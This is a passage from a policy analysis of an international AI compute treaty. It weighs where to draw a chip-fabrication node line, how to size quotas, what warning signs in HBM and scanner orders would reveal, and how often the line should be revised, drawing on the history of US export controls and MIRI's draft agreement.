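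China would object to a line at 7nm from a weak starting position, since only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Letting China import AI chips could compensate it. The US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and McGuire estimates that 3 million of them would give China more compute in one year than it could otherwise make annually until 2028 or 2029. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so 3 million would also exceed the 2.6 million in the middle case for a line at 7nm. A much smaller import quota might be enough to win China's agreement, though critics of the H200 decision would probably oppose that too.

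### Which aims favour which line

How much the compute left free by a line matters depends on the size of the treaty's quota. Suppose the quota is a tenth of 2026 sales, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year. In the middle case, uncapped fabs would add twice the quota with a line at 5nm, about 80% of it with a line at 7nm and 15% with a line at 16nm. If the quota were half of 2026 sales, they would add 40%, 16% and 3% of it. A tighter quota therefore needs a line at an older node to be effective.

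A line at 5nm fits a short agreement that aims to slow the largest developers and has to start before China will admit inspectors. This line depends on keeping makers outside China from going back to 7nm. A quota on HBM is the most practical way to do that, since a few companies make nearly all of it. If 7nm makers had to rely on China's own memory, SMIC's wafers would supply far less than the table suggests. The drafter would have to assume that stacked DRAM and designs without HBM stay marginal for several years, which looks optimistic given current work in China.

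The case for a line at 7nm is strongest when the treaty has to bind the United States and China at roughly their best processes, but members won't open chip designs to inspectors. This choice depends on 12nm chips staying near the performance of the V100 or Groq's processor, and on inspectors being able to monitor 14nm fabs well enough to catch a conversion. If the simulated 12nm designs were even half as good as claimed, a wafer of them would supply about as much compute as a wafer of A100s.

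If the treaty limits only AI chips, a line at 16nm is much better for a tight cap meant to last many years. It is the only one of the three lines whose high case stays within a few percent of present sales, so it depends least on guesses about future designs. However, governments would have to trust a chip-level test and let inspectors into fabs that mostly make parts for cars and networks. If the cap instead applied to all chips made on the covered processes, a line at 16nm would put ordinary products at risk to cover about 2 million H100-equivalents a year, and a line at 7nm would usually be better.

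If the aim is to enforce a strict limit on training, the drafter should choose the line based on how much it helps data-centre monitoring. Fewer unregistered chips would make that monitoring easier, which favours setting the line at an older node. But money and inspectors would do more good monitoring data centres than moving the line from 16nm to 28nm.

### Signs that a line is in the wrong place

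The earliest warning would be new AI designs for the best uncapped node. A new chip takes about 18 months to develop, and a fab has to order a set of masks before it can print one. If uncapped fabs reported every mask set for a large logic die, the treaty body would learn of a new AI chip months before volume production. It could also set a wafer volume that triggers a review. For example, 2,000 wafers a month on 12nm would supply 130,000 H100-equivalents a year with V100-class chips and over 600,000 with the simulated designs, so a review at that level would come early enough. If the line were at 7nm, AI designs for the best uncapped node would already exist, in Groq's processor and Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000.

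Memory orders would reveal undeclared chips. The treaty body could multiply the number of declared AI chips by the number of HBM stacks each needs and compare the result with HBM shipments. Even with only one modern stack each, V100-class chips from 10,000 wafers a month would use 5 million stacks a year, too many to dismiss as a rounding error. This check would miss chips that use only SRAM, as well as stacked DRAM, for which orders of bonding machines would be a better sign.

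Scanner orders are harder to interpret, because Chinese fabs already buy so many. Inspectors should look for a fab with more scanners than its declared products require. A 28nm fab starting 30,000 wafers a month, with about 40 exposures per wafer, needs about 14.4 million exposures a year. Six immersion scanners could do that at their theoretical top speed, or a dozen at half speed, and the fab would need fewer if cheaper machines handled some of the layers. If it ordered 30, inspectors should ask it to explain the extra machines.

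Rising wafer prices on old nodes would not by themselves show that AI chips are crowding out other products. Prices also rise because AI servers need mature-node power chips, whatever the cap covers, and because TSMC is cutting its mature capacity. Comparing price changes at neighbouring nodes would be more informative. With a line at 7nm, if prices rose at 12nm but stayed flat at 28nm and 40nm, that would suggest AI designers were buying the 12nm wafers. With a line at 16nm, the comparison would be between 28nm and 40nm.

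A line can also be too strict. Makers of ordinary products would then ask for more and more exemptions, and capped fabs would have idle machines while their customers waited for chips. Inspectors might find that the extra plants covered by a line at an older node never made anything close to an AI chip. Governments will hear about these problems because the affected companies will complain. Nobody has the same reason to report that a line is too loose, so the treaty body needs its own data on that.

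### How often to revise the line

The US controls on AI chips have changed about once every eight months since they began:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls, covering chips at or above the A100's level and logic production at 16/14nm or below |
| October 2023 | New chip limits, after Nvidia built versions that met the old ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools |
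| January 2025 | The foundry rule |
| April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20, which had met the 2023 limits |
| December 2025 | Plan to allow sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | A limit on the total performance that a data centre can offer to certain foreign companies |

Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* uses part of this history to argue that fixed technical thresholds fall behind the industry. He says hardly anyone in the industry considered 16/14nm advanced even in October 2022, when the leaders were already making chips at 7nm and 5nm. He wants a standing technical advisory process and regular updates. Triolo works for a firm that advises companies on their business in China, so he may give extra weight to the costs of controls, but the record supports his point that designers adapt quickly. Nvidia built chips to meet each version of the limits, and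 the US government took 12 months to tighten the first version and another 18 to restrict the H20.

His argument works less well for the node line. The US government has changed its chip limits repeatedly but kept the 16/14nm threshold, because Nvidia could design around a performance limit but SMIC could not turn its 7nm process into a different one. A cap also has a different purpose from a definition of "advanced". If the line moved with the industry's idea of the leading edge, 7nm would eventually become uncapped, even though a 7nm wafer would supply just as much AI compute as before, and probably more, since designs would have improved.

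Fixed rules have other advantages. A fab takes years to build and stays in use for decades, and its owner will spend less on land and machines if a committee might soon cap its main process. Companies would also lobby before each review. States could build up production on a process just before a review, hoping to make it too costly to cap.

But a fixed line would fail if 12nm designs improved as much as the simulations suggest, or if fabs learned to convert in months. MIRI's draft deals with this by allowing changes at several speeds. Its technical body could update most definitions unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. The body's director could make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to 30 days, and a conference would review the whole agreement every three years. Fundamental changes would need consensus.

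Three years is too long between reviews of chip-level limits. A designer could build a chip just under the limit in half that time and sell it for the other half. An annual review would suit those limits better, with the power to act sooner when a trigger such as the 2,000-wafer threshold is met. Three years is about right for the node line, because fab conversions take one to two years and fab owners need notice. The treaty could allow the line to move to an older node after a year's warning, but require consensus to move it to a newer one.

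The United States and China may often be unable to agree, so the text also has to specify what happens when a review ends without agreement. If the old limits lapsed, either country could end the cap by refusing to negotiate. If they stayed in force, the country that gained most from the uncapped node could block every correction. A better default would be to reduce the quota automatically by the amount of uncapped compute that inspectors had measured in the previous year. Each country would then lose quota until both agreed to revise the line, though they would first have to agree on how to measure the uncapped compute.
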